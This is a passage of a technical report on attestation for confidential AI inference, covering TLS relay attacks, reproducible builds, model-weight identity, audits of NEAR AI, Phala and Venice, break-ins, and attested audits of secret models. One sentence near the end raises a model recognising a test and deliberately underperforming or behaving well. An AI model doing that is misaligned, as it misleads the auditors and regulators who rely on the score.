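The researchers prefer to fix this by attesting after the TLS handshake. Both ends can then derive a value, called exported keying material, from the connection's secrets. The TEE puts this value in the report data, and the client compares it with the value it derived.

A relay attack involves two connections, one between the client and the attacker and one between the attacker and the TEE. They have different secrets and therefore different exported values, E₁ and E₂. The software in the TEE will quote only E₂, while the client expects E₁, so the check fails even if the attacker has stolen the server's private key. The client must send nothing confidential until the check passes. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) says that Google, Microsoft and the SCONE platform already attest after the handshake.

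Engineers in SEAT, the IETF's working group on the subject, disagree about whether this is the only safe choice. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, an IETF draft from August 2026, keeps attestation inside the handshake but binds the evidence to a hash of the first message from each side. Those messages contain both sides' new Diffie-Hellman values, so every connection has a different hash. According to the draft, this resists relaying as well as exported keying material does.

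Sardar and colleagues reject this because the hash includes no shared secret. The draft's response is that the hash only has to be unique to the connection, not secret. This seems right for the attack described above. The attacker has to use their own Diffie-Hellman value with the client, so the hash in the TEE's quote will not match the client's. But this works only if the measured software computes the hash from its own handshake. The draft also allows TLS to run outside the TEE, in which case the host could supply a hash from any connection. The draft makes its argument in prose, without a machine-checked proof.

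The group has not ruled out either approach. In November 2025, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, area director Paul Wouters told the group to choose the best solution and said, "Nothing is excluded at this point." But the group's charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages, and the fix that Sardar and colleagues proposed for attestation during the handshake alters one of them. That fix also reaches only the middle level of binding.

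Attesting during the handshake is usually justified by speed because it saves a network round trip, but that saving is small compared with the time attestation itself takes. In a test by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, reported in Sardar's July draft, opening a network connection to a neighboring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. Setting up TLS and generating the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP and 1,020 on TDX, and verifying the TDX evidence added 340. Rudy's figures are preliminary and come from one laboratory, and a round trip between continents would take longer.

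Sakurai argues that a custody endorsement also helps against relaying if the report data includes the server's certificate. That would protect against keys stolen with an interposer, but not against an attacker who obtained the TLS key through a software bug or weak random numbers in an endorsed machine.

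## Does attestation show which code and which model produced the answer?

A signed receipt can show that software with a particular measurement produced an answer. The measurement is only a number, so someone has to match it to source code, then read that code and judge whether it does what the provider promises. Identifying the model takes separate evidence, because a measurement of the serving software might not include the weights it loads.

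### From source code to a measured hash

Suppose a provider publishes its source code s, and a build process B turns that source into a disk image. If the build is reproducible, anyone who runs B on s gets exactly the same bytes, so an outsider can check that

H(B(s)) = published hash = measured hash

Many ordinary builds fail this test because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps or file paths, which change the hash. Launch settings can also change the measurement. VPSBG, a hosting company that lets customers rebuild its firmware, warns that two otherwise identical SEV-SNP machines have different measurements if they have different numbers of virtual processors. A published measurement is therefore useful only with its configuration.

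A client that lacks one of the links has to replace it with an assumption:

| Link | What an outsider can do with it | What the client must assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published source | Read the code and look for logging or leaks | The provider describes its code truthfully |
| Reproducible build | Confirm that the binary came from that source | The builder added nothing, and nobody tampered with its build system |
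| Published hash | Know which measurement to expect | The measurement in the first quote it saw was the right one |
| Measured hash in a verified quote | Confirm that the machine loaded that binary | The operator runs the version it published |
| Public log of releases | See every version that clients may accept | The provider has not made a special version for one customer |

Signatures alone don't stop a provider from signing a special build that reads one customer's prompts and running it only for that customer. If the client accepts only releases that appear in an append-only public log, the provider has to leave a public record of the special build. This deters cheating only if somebody watches the log and investigates entries they cannot explain.

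Two live services have part of this in place. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, each release of its policy for AMD machines lists the approved measurements. Each release is signed with Sigstore, an open-source signing system, and appears in Sigstore's public log, Rekor. Customers can check whether the hash of the policy that the verifier applied matches the one in the log. The log shows which measurements Cohere approved, but it won't show what the measured programs do until Cohere publishes its serving software, as planned, and outsiders can rebuild it.

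NEAR AI records each new configuration hash on Base, a public blockchain. *Is private inference real yet?* describes a client, hermes-agent, that does not connect after a configuration change until its maintainers have reviewed and accepted the new hash. The dashboard's daily tests don't cover reproducible builds or image digests, so passing them is not evidence about source code.

A configuration hash also doesn't always fix which programs run. These configuration files list the containers (packaged programs) that a machine should run. The hash fixes the program if the file names the container by its digest, but if the file uses a changeable tag such as "latest", the operator can point the tag to a different program without changing the hash.

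### Google's firmware: signed, but nobody outside can rebuild it

Confidential machines on Google Cloud boot using firmware that Google builds from its own version of edk2, an open-source firmware toolkit. On TDX, the runtime registers are evidence about the kernel only if this firmware is trustworthy.

Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how a customer can check it on TDX:

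1. The customer takes MRTD from the quote and downloads the file of that name from a public storage bucket. The file is a launch endorsement, a statement signed by Google.
2. The customer checks the signature up to Google's root certificate.
3. The customer looks for the quote's MRTD among the endorsement's expected values, which can differ with the machine's memory size.
4. The endorsement also contains a SHA-384 digest of the firmware. The customer uses it to download the binary, then hashes the binary to confirm the match.

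The customer then has a copy of the exact firmware that started the machine, which is more than many providers offer, but the copy is machine code. Google answered "Not currently" when a user asked, in the Google Cloud forum thread *Open source OVMF binaries*, whether it publishes the source in a form that others could rebuild, ideally byte for byte.

The engineer replied that Google could make one version reproducible, but that each update to edk2 or the compiler could introduce new differences that somebody would have to track down. The engineer hoped to offer signed provenance instead, which is a signed record from the build system of the source and steps that produced a binary. That would be useful, but outsiders would have to trust Google's build system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that Google uses a proprietary toolchain, and that outsiders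 have to reverse-engineer the firmware to learn what it does.

The user then asked whether customers ultimately have to trust Google's firmware. The reply did not dispute this, but said the signatures at least assure customers that they are getting "institutionally-endorsed firmwares" that passed Google's internal controls, rather than one-off builds that might suggest a targeted attack.

That argument is reasonable for a rogue employee who cannot get a build signed. It is weak for Google itself, which controls the signing key and could add an endorsement for a special build to the storage bucket, since the bucket is not an append-only log. The customer must therefore trust Google's firmware, which is still a much smaller assumption than trusting all the software on the host.

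Open firmware isn't enough to show which code produced the answer either. Eisoldt and colleagues found in early 2025 that AWS published the source of its SEV-SNP firmware and that outsiders could reproduce its measurement. However, AWS also modified the customer's operating system image with a closed-source tool before launch, and customers could not export the result. The launch measurement covered only the firmware, so customers could not verify the larger operating system image that AWS had changed.

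Google has made more progress on showing where a machine is. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a registry where customers can look up the processor identifier from Intel's certificate to find the machine's zone. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and instance number into the quote's MROWNER field. The host sets that field and a machine elsewhere could copy the value, so the link to Google depends on the registry. This partly answers the complaint that Google's quotes could come from anybody's basement, but it doesn't show what the firmware does.

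### Code that arrives from the host

A customer who has the source code for every measured component could still miss code that the host supplies during startup. Trail of Bits concluded from its WhatsApp audit that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability." The ACPI tables mentioned earlier are an example, because the guest's kernel runs the small programs inside them with access to private memory.

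*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed how a malicious host could use these programs to take over a confidential virtual machine. The processor does not block the attack because the guest is accessing its own memory. The attack does not depend on one operating system or processor maker, and the paper demonstrated it on both Linux and Windows.

The researchers loaded the malicious table from inside the guest because they did not control the hosts of the cloud machines they tested. *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) describes how Edgeless Systems ran the attack from a host it did control, sending a table to a guest running its own product, Contrast.

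Whether attestation reveals the attack depends on when the tables arrive and who measures them:

- On SEV-SNP, the host can supply the tables after the launch measurement, and the hardware has no runtime registers to record them. The quote looks the same with or without the malicious table.
- On TDX, the firmware can measure the tables into RTMR0, so a malicious table changes the quote.

The TDX protection works only if the verifier compares RTMR0 with a value that somebody has examined. This is difficult because the tables depend on the number of processors, the amount of memory and the attached devices. Meyer considered approving a value for each configuration but found that the list would grow too long to audit. Google said in its forum reply that it makes no specific guarantees about the runtime registers and that RTMR0 changes with the size of the machine. A customer could record the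 value from one startup and watch for changes, but would have to assume that nobody had tampered with the first startup.

Turning off ACPI removes the danger but makes the machine much less useful. According to Meyer, the guest can then fail to recognize multiple processors and many devices.

Takekoshi and colleagues propose a better fix, a sandbox that lets the programs access only unencrypted memory, which the guest already shares with the host. In tests on 18 combinations of cloud provider, operating system and processor, the sandbox blocked the attack, and the legitimate programs never needed private memory. The Linux version took 396 lines of code. Each memory access by a sandboxed program became 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but these accesses are few and happen mostly at startup.

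Once the verifier confirms that the measured kernel contains the sandbox, it no longer needs an approved value for every table. Contrast now uses this approach, and Privasys' *ACPI* (2026) proposes a Linux patch that applies the same rule. Customers of other services may want to ask whether their provider's kernel has such a restriction.

### Why measured software can load the wrong weights

Suppose a container starts, downloads a model by name from a server, and begins answering prompts. The measurement covers the program that downloads the weights but not the weights themselves, so if the server changes them between Monday and Tuesday, the quotes from both days contain the same measurements. The same problem arises if the container reads its weights from the host's disk.

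Developers can close the gap in several ways:

| Method | How it works | If somebody swaps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hash in the measured code | The program hashes the weights after loading them and compares the result with a fixed value | The program refuses to start |
| Verified disk image | The kernel checks each block of the disk against a measured root hash | The kernel refuses to read the changed block |
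| Runtime register | The program hashes the weights and extends a register with the result | The service starts, but the quote changes |
| Report data | The program puts the hash in the quote for a particular task | The task runs, but its quote has a different hash |

In the first method, the program must hash the copy in protected memory that it will use. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads the file again, the host can replace the file between the two reads.

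A Linux feature called dm-verity provides the verified disk image. It divides the disk into blocks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. The kernel can then check each block as it reads it, without first hashing the whole disk. Cohere puts the root hash of its system disk on the kernel command line, so the measurement of that line covers everything on the disk. A provider could mount model weights the same way, and each new model would have a new measurement.

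A runtime register is more convenient for a provider that changes models often, because the software image can stay the same. The verifier replays the event log to find the hash of the weights. But measurements can only be added to a register, not removed. If a server has loaded three models since it started, all three appear in the log, and the register doesn't show which one answered a given prompt. To identify it, the software has to include that model's hash in a receipt or in the report data.

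A company doesn't have to publish its weights for any of this, since a hash doesn't reveal them. Customers can compare hashes to check that Tuesday's model is the same as Monday's. But they can't identify the model from a hash of secret weights unless somebody they trust has examined the weights and vouches for the hash. A compressed version of a model has a different hash from the original, so a provider that serves one needs a separate hash for it.

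### PAL*M's design and what it costs

PAL*M, the research system whose dataset hashing came up earlier, puts the model's identity into a quote for each task. For a single prompt, Chantasantitam and colleagues have the measured software record

h(M), h(T), h(q), h(r) and g

where M is the model's weights, T is its tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model reads), q is the prompt, r is the answer and g is the token from the GPU's attestation. In a longer chat, the software also records a hash of the conversation so far, so the operator cannot invent earlier messages without detection.

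The software joins these values to the name of the task and the client's challenge. In practice, it puts a hash of the result in the report data, so the verifier needs the full list to check the hash. The verifier then compares h(M) with a reference value from an authority it trusts, so it never has to see the weights.

The same method can cover how a model was made. A record of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision, contains the hashes of the model before and after. A verifier can link that record to the record for a prompt and so connect the answer to the original model.

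The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. The proof treats the trust domain and its GPU as one protected unit, so it doesn't model an operator who reassigns the GPU. Physical attacks and side channels are out of scope.

They measured the cost on a TDX server with one H100, comparing each task with the same task in a trust domain without PAL\*M. The last column gives the extra time as a share of the total, which is how the paper reports overhead:

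| Task | Model | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% |
| One prompt | Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s | 40.6 s | 45.5% |
| Chat of 50 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% |
| Chat of 50 prompts | Gemma-3-4B | 471.2 s | 489.7 s | 3.8% |
| Quantization | Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | Llama-3.1-8B | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
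| Benchmark test, data in memory | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 min | 7.9 min | 2.5% |
| Dataset preparation, data on disk | None | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% |

This way of counting makes the worst cases look milder. The single Llama prompt took almost three times as long, but an overhead of 66.4% sounds like a two-thirds increase. The overhead for the Llama chat is also slightly above the "<11% overhead for common operations" in the paper's abstract.

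Still, the figures are encouraging for a real service. Nearly all the extra time for one Llama prompt, 27.2 seconds, went on hashing, mostly of the 15 gigabytes of weights. The whole 50-prompt chat needed 28.3 seconds of hashing, so most of the hashing time comes from loading the model rather than answering prompts. A server that keeps the model in protected memory could hash it once at startup. At the same speed, a 700-gigabyte model would take about 21 minutes, which is inconvenient but not a serious obstacle, and hashing parts of it in parallel should be faster. Producing the CPU and GPU evidence took about a second each time, so a provider would probably sign receipts with an attested key rather than request a new quote for every answer.

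### The substitution of May 5, 2026

On May 5, 2026, hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI, and the service supplied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a different company's model. *Is private inference real yet?* calls this a "live silent substitution". The dashboard gives no reason for the substitution, which may have been deliberate or the result of an old model name that pointed to a replacement.

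The client compares the model name that the service reports with the name it requested, and in this case the two didn't match. It also pins the approved configuration, the operating system image and the key management service's public key for each model, but according to the dashboard, the simple name comparison caught the problem.

A user reading the answers might never have noticed, since both models write fluent text. Every client should make this comparison because it takes little effort and catches accidental routing errors. But it relies on the service to report the name truthfully. An operator running a cheaper model could still pass by reporting the name "DeepSeek-V3.1". To detect this, the client needs a hash of the weights from measured software and a trusted record of the correct hash for DeepSeek-V3.1.

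### An exact identity is not a guarantee of quality

Attestation can identify a program exactly even if the program has a serious flaw. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes a flaw in the way several confidential computing systems encrypted their disks. The affected machines would still have produced accurate quotes for their vulnerable software. An attacker needed write access to the encrypted disk, which a malicious host has, but Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw.

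Trail of Bits told relying parties to reject the old versions when they appear in attestation reports. This is easy to forget because a client's list of accepted measurements tends to grow with each release, and an old hash remains valid until somebody removes it. If the list still contains last year's version, an operator can go back to that version and exploit a flaw that has since been fixed.

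Safe code can also run with unsafe settings. For example, if a serving program has an option to log every prompt and the host can turn it on through an unmeasured setting, the quote will not change. Microsoft's confidential containers address this with a policy that fixes each container's commands and environment variables, and the attestation report includes a hash of that policy. However, when Eisoldt and colleagues studied the service, the program that enforces the policy was closed source, so customers had to trust Microsoft. A measured setting can still be unsafe, since a quote can accurately describe a development image that lets the operator log in.

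A matching model hash likewise shows only which weights the service loaded. Those weights include any errors, biases or hidden behavior from training, so the model can give a false answer or dangerous advice even when every signature and measurement is correct.

Learning how a model behaves requires testing it, and attestation can help show which model was tested. PAL\*M can produce a quote that links a benchmark score to the hashes of the model, the tokenizer and the test data. A customer who later sees the same model hash in a receipt knows that the score belongs to the model that answered. The score doesn't show that a particular answer is true, and a model can score well on a general-knowledge test and still be unsafe.

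## What have audits and incidents at live inference services shown?

A service can run on genuine hardware, load the right model and still leave its operator or an intruder a way to read prompts. Outsiders have found several such gaps by comparing live quotes with public code, and two providers reported break-ins in November 2026. Neither break-in seems to have involved an attack on the hardware.

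### A daily test of four providers

Miller runs the dashboard *Is private inference real yet?* Each day a program requests attestation evidence from several services, checks it, and publishes the results along with its own code. Its columns have these meanings:

| Column | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Nonce bound | The evidence contains the nonce that the program sent |
| TDX quote | The verifier accepted the quote |
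| Report data binds key | The report data covers the service's public key |
| GPU attested | The GPU evidence passed |
| Key derives to address | The public key produces the signing address that the service gave |
| Compose hash committed | The evidence covers the hash of the configuration file that lists the containers |
| Backend attested | The machine behind a gateway has acceptable evidence too |
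| Surface | Every check required for that type of service passed |

A snapshot from May 2026 has 22 rows from four providers, and nearly every row is for a single model. One of the four, RedPill, offers models on Phala's machines and also forwards requests to NEAR AI and Chutes.

| Service | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | 4 | Six checks passed, backend check failed |
| NEAR AI | 2 | Model not found |
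| RedPill, on Phala's machines | 2 | Five passed, two blank |
| RedPill, through NEAR AI | 2 | Five passed, compose hash blank, backend check failed |
| RedPill, through Chutes | 2 | Three passed, four blank |
| Tinfoil | 4 | All blank |
| Tinfoil | 2 | Connection failed |
| Venice | 1 | Six passed, backend check failed, overall pass |
| Venice | 2 | No reply within 60 seconds |
| Venice | 1 | No attestation available for the model |

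Only one of the 22 rows passed overall, but that is a poor estimate of how many services are secure, because seven rows are errors rather than failed checks. One of these errors may come from a mistake in the dashboard. The program requested "e2ee-uncensored-24b-p" from Venice, but the dashboard's notes list the model as "e2ee-venice-uncensored-24b-p".

Tinfoil's four blank rows don't clearly indicate failures either, because a blank can mean that the service withheld required evidence or that the check doesn't apply. Tinfoil's machines use AMD's SEV-SNP, so the TDX column can't apply to them, and a manual review of Tinfoil was favorable.

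The only row that passed, Venice's GLM-5 model, did so because of a scoring rule. The model ran on NEAR AI's machines and got the same marks as the four NEAR AI rows, including the failed backend check. The dashboard apparently requires that check for NEAR AI's type of service but not for Venice's. If it had applied the same rule to both, either none or five of the 22 rows would have passed.

In March and April 2026, NEAR AI changed its gateway to verify the CPU and GPU evidence of each backend machine before using it. But NEAR AI had not given the gateway a list of approved configurations, so it would accept any trust domain with current firmware, whatever software it ran. hermes-agent closes this gap on the customer's side with its pinned configurations.

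A pass in the table is also weaker than a full verification, because the dashboard relied on the Phala tool that did not check the signatures on Intel's and NVIDIA's tokens. Miller supplements the table with manual verdicts on matters a program can't easily test, such as backdoors and how a provider announces upgrades. Stage 1 is better than Stage 0.

| Service | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
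| NEAR AI, used with hermes-agent | Stage 1 | Public record of configuration changes, and a client that refuses unreviewed ones |
| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | The settings that the operator controls do not affect how the service handles prompts |
| RedPill, on Phala's machines | Stage 0 | The operator can log in |
| RedPill, through Chutes | Stage 0 | No GPU result or configuration hash to examine |
| Venice's infrastructure | Stage 0 to 1 | Depends on whose machines run the model |
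| Venice's instructions for AI agents | Stage 0 | They leave out the standard verification steps |

### Development images that let the operator log in

The RedPill verdict concerns the operating system image. In May 2026, every model that RedPill ran on Phala's machines started from a development version of Phala's dstack software, which includes a remote login server. At startup, a script copies a login key supplied by the operator into the list of keys accepted for root, the account with full control of the machine.

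An operator with a root login to the guest can read prompts even when the quote is valid and the TDX debug bit is 0, because the login goes through the guest's own software.

The measured configuration includes the script, so anyone who reads it can see that the script installs a key, but the key itself arrives in a setting that the operator can change. A client cannot check whether the operator has installed a key, and the dashboard says that no client-side check can close this gap. However, a client can compare the image's hash with a list of production images and refuse to connect if it isn't there. The production image has no login server, and Phala could have switched to it without changing the rest of the configuration, but had not done so when the dashboard recorded the problem on May 5.

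### Bednar's audit of Venice

A development image also turned up in the path that Venice's encrypted prompts take, according to a 2026 audit described in Juraj Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. Bednar wrote *venice-e2ee-proxy*, the client discussed earlier, so he knows the system well but isn't a disinterested reviewer.

The proxy encrypts each prompt for a gateway that Phala runs in a TEE. The gateway forwards the decrypted prompt to an attested router, which sends it to a machine with a GPU. Bednar verified the chain through the second hop. His list of what the evidence leaves open is longer:

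- The gateway runs a development dstack image. It also builds its program at startup, using files kept from earlier builds, so no measurement identifies the exact program that ran.
- Somebody may have installed a root login key, and the attestation doesn't show whether they did.
- The measured settings allow public logs and detailed error logs, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
- On Venice's route, the gateway records the result of its check on the next machine but doesn't stop if the check fails.
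- The measurements do not cover the serving software or the model's weights.

The fourth item conflicts with Phala's description of its gateway, in which a provider without the required evidence never receives the prompt. It also conflicts with Bednar's introduction, which says customers can trust the second machine because the gateway's code fails when the check fails. On Venice's route, a customer might learn from a record that the second machine failed its check, but only after that machine had received the prompt in plaintext.

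Bednar concludes that the attestation proves less than the phrase "private inference" suggests but gives much more evidence than a promise not to log. The second claim seems generous for this configuration. The evidence rules out Venice's network staff reading customers' messages, except through the reply-key flaw that Bednar and other volunteers missed. But if the gateway operator can log in as root, the customer is relying on Phala's promise instead of Venice's.

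### The break-in at Phala

The incident at Phala came to light during a study by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million bait prompts to AI services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The prompts contained unique links and fake login credentials for Amazon's cloud. Each credential appeared in only one place, so anyone who tried it must have read the prompt containing it. Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from inside three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests had a zero-retention flag.

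OpenRouter announced on November 22, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers from its marketplace. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three providers as of December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Miller reports that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. The evidence for Phala is that OpenRouter's announcement links to a preliminary incident report from Phala, and that Phala's traffic from OpenRouter fell from 40–75 billion tokens a day to zero after November 11.

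Phala runs all its inference in TEEs, which should have kept an intruder on its network from reading prompts. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, explains that an attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection, and that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. The developer Steve Phillips had already reported similar cases of production traffic passing through software left in a bypass mode, so Phala had some warning.

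The result of an attestation check would have depended on what the bypass switched off. If the server was working without a TEE, it could not have produced a valid quote for its own key, and a client that required one would not have sent the prompt. If the bypass was a setting in software that still ran inside a TEE, the quote would have verified up to Intel's root certificate. A client could then have detected the bypass only by comparing the measured configuration with an approved production version, and only if the measurements covered that setting.

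Most of Phala's customers probably could not check its attestation, because most of its traffic came through OpenRouter. Dragos warns that every company on such a route can see the whole prompt. A customer who sends plaintext to a marketplace has not encrypted it to an attested key. OpenRouter says it will now run its own bait tests and verify where providers forward requests, but its list of measures doesn't mention checking attestation.

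Bait complements attestation because it can reveal theft from a machine whose quote is valid, but only after the thief uses what they stole.

Phala had suffered a different attack five months earlier, on its service that rents out confidential virtual machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the cloud interface that let an attacker change customers' machines. The attacker spent about seven hours building tools on their own machines, then added a malicious startup script to many of the customers' machines, working slowly to avoid notice. A customer reported the attack on June 1, about 16 hours after the first confirmed change. Phala fixed the flaw an hour later, stopped the affected machines, and told customers to replace them and change their secrets, since the script may have read decrypted settings. dstack measures startup scripts, so the altered machines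 should have had a new configuration hash. A client that pinned the old hash would have refused to connect, but checking only Intel's signatures would not have revealed the change.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

At NEAR AI the attacker got inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that serves its models. The attacker ran code on one inference server and moved from there into other systems. NEAR AI lists the following damage:

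- On November 8, the attacker could have observed requests on that server as it processed them, including confidential ones.
- The attacker downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details for about 100 users.
- They retrieved data including chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that didn't use a TEE.
- Logs exposed the access keys of two cloud customers.

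NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had accessed conversations stored in its Private Chat product or files uploaded to it. It fixed SGLang on every server, replaced its credentials, took Private Chat offline and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers.

Miller gives a fuller account of the cause, in which NEAR AI shares more of the blame. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights can run code contained in the data it receives. An administrator is supposed to protect the function with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. A second flaw in NEAR AI's own proxy let outside requests reach an administrative function, and the attacker used this flaw between November 6 and 8. NEAR AI's report mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy.

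A client's attestation check would almost certainly have passed throughout, even in hermes-agent with its pinned configurations, because the attacker took over approved software after it had started. NEAR AI likewise says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from flaws in the software running inside the protected environment.

Publishing the configuration gave outsiders a chance to find the problem first. teemoon, which makes an Android client for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy separated those functions from the internet. It missed that one function could run code and that the proxy had a flaw. An attacker could read the same files, so publishing them makes a service safer only if somebody acts on what reviewers find.

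### TDX and an H100 on Google Cloud

Volunteers have done most of the testing of these services, but a security company, CENSUS, tested the underlying platform. For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), CENSUS used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It obtained quotes and verified them both through Intel Trust Authority and with data taken directly from Intel.

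CENSUS also tried to trace the measurements back to known software, with mixed results:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel and its settings (RTMR1) | CENSUS built an Ubuntu image, and the quote matched the predicted value exactly |
| Intel's quoting enclave | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and got the expected hash |
| Google's firmware (MRTD) | Google's tool reproduced the value, but the source was partly closed |
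| TDX module (MRSEAM) | Intel provided no way for outsiders to rebuild it |
| RTMR0 | CENSUS did not try to predict it, because it varies too much |

Anyone relying on the TDX module therefore had to accept a vendor's value for its hash. CENSUS also confirmed that the GPU report doesn't establish the driver's integrity, and suggested dm-verity as one way to do that.

Intel's composite CPU and GPU attestation didn't work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two attestations itself. Its server put a hash of its TLS certificate in the TDX quote, and the client checked that the GPU attestation service presented the same certificate. A matching certificate shows that the attested trust domain relayed the GPU result. However, the server chose the nonce for the GPU check, so the client had to trust the server's measured code to choose a new one.

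CENSUS sent the first version of its study to Google and Intel for comment. CENSUS reports its own tests carefully but is less reliable on Intel's key design. The study says only Intel can access the private half of the PCK, but the TEE.fail researchers later extracted that key from a machine. The tests date from April 2025, and Google and Intel may have fixed some of the problems since.

### Few professional audits, and none that stays current

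Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's Private Inference, eight of them high-severity. One arose because the system loaded some settings after it had taken its measurements. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the LD_PRELOAD setting, which tells Linux to load an extra library into a program, to run their own code without changing the measurement. If a company with Meta's resources had eight serious flaws before launch, smaller providers with less review probably have some that nobody has reported.

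Those providers have had very little professional review. Phala's and NEAR AI's services run on dstack, and so Venice's encrypted models also depend on it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of dstack, by zkSecurity, and of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it. Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of dstack between May 26 and June 13, 2025, and Phala addressed their findings in version 0.5.3. By May 2026, RedPill was running later versions, 0.5.5 and 0.5.8. The audit did not cover SGLang or the way each provider configures its machines, where NEAR AI's problems arose.

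Volunteers fill part of the gap in auditing, at no cost to the providers. Some write client software for the services they review, which gives them a reason to look closely but also to want the services to succeed. They tend to examine providers that publish their code, so a provider may have no published flaws because nobody can inspect it.

Any audit also becomes outdated with the next release. teemoon had dozens of NEAR AI images to review in about four months, and changing one setting can invalidate a favorable finding. If a client accepts only the measurements that reviewers examined, their findings at least apply to the machine it is about to use.

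## What could attested inference offer auditors and regulators?

An auditor testing a closed AI model needs access to it, but the developer wants to keep the weights secret. If the auditor sends the developer the test questions instead, the developer can train the model to pass. Supporters of attestation say a TEE can solve this by having both sides send their secrets to a machine that neither can read, which then signs the result. A developer could also prove facts about a live service, such as which safety filter it runs, without revealing its users' conversations.

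### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built such a test. It works as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a public software image. The developer and the auditor each verify it, then encrypt their secrets to its attested key: the developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test code and questions.
2. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox and outputs a single overall score.
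3. It publishes an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A public log keeps the record.
4. When users later connect to the service, another TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and score.

The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight and ran it on the CPU. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarization and toxic output. The GPU column below is for the same model at 16-bit precision.

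| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

In their paper's introduction, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of inference in the enclave at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the second figure compares a CPU outside the enclave with the GPU. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from using a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times.

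That estimate now looks too high. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran a knowledge benchmark on an H100 in confidential mode. Measuring the model and questions took 1% to 2.5% of the total time when the questions fit in memory, and 8% to 11% when they stayed on disk. Confidential mode also adds overhead, but usually much less than a factor of two. The added running time is therefore no longer a strong objection to attested testing.

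The PAL*M system can also produce evidence about training. A developer could use this to prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset without publishing the dataset. In a test that trained GPT-2 on a collection of books, the measurements took 0.014% of the total time with the data in memory and 5.6% with the data on disk. Measurement took 38% to 43% of the time in tasks that prove a statistic about the data itself, such as how an attribute is distributed across its records, but a developer needs to do this only once per dataset.

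An attested score is limited evidence of safety. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the two can behave differently, as the accuracy figures above suggest, although the context length also differed between those runs. A regulator should require a test of the exact version that users get, which is easier now that one confidential virtual machine can use eight GPUs. A model might also recognize the test and deliberately do badly or behave well, and its score would still be correctly signed.

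The platform is also a weak point. Schnabl and colleagues want protection against attackers who can take snapshots of memory, but Nitro doesn't protect against an AWS insider with access to the hardware. They suggest running the test on several vendors' TEEs so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also gives attackers more ways to steal the weights and the questions, since breaking any one TEE would expose both.

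### Proving that a safety filter ran

A test before release doesn't show which safeguards a service uses afterwards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. A developer often wants to keep an agent's instructions private while proving that a well-known filter checks its output.

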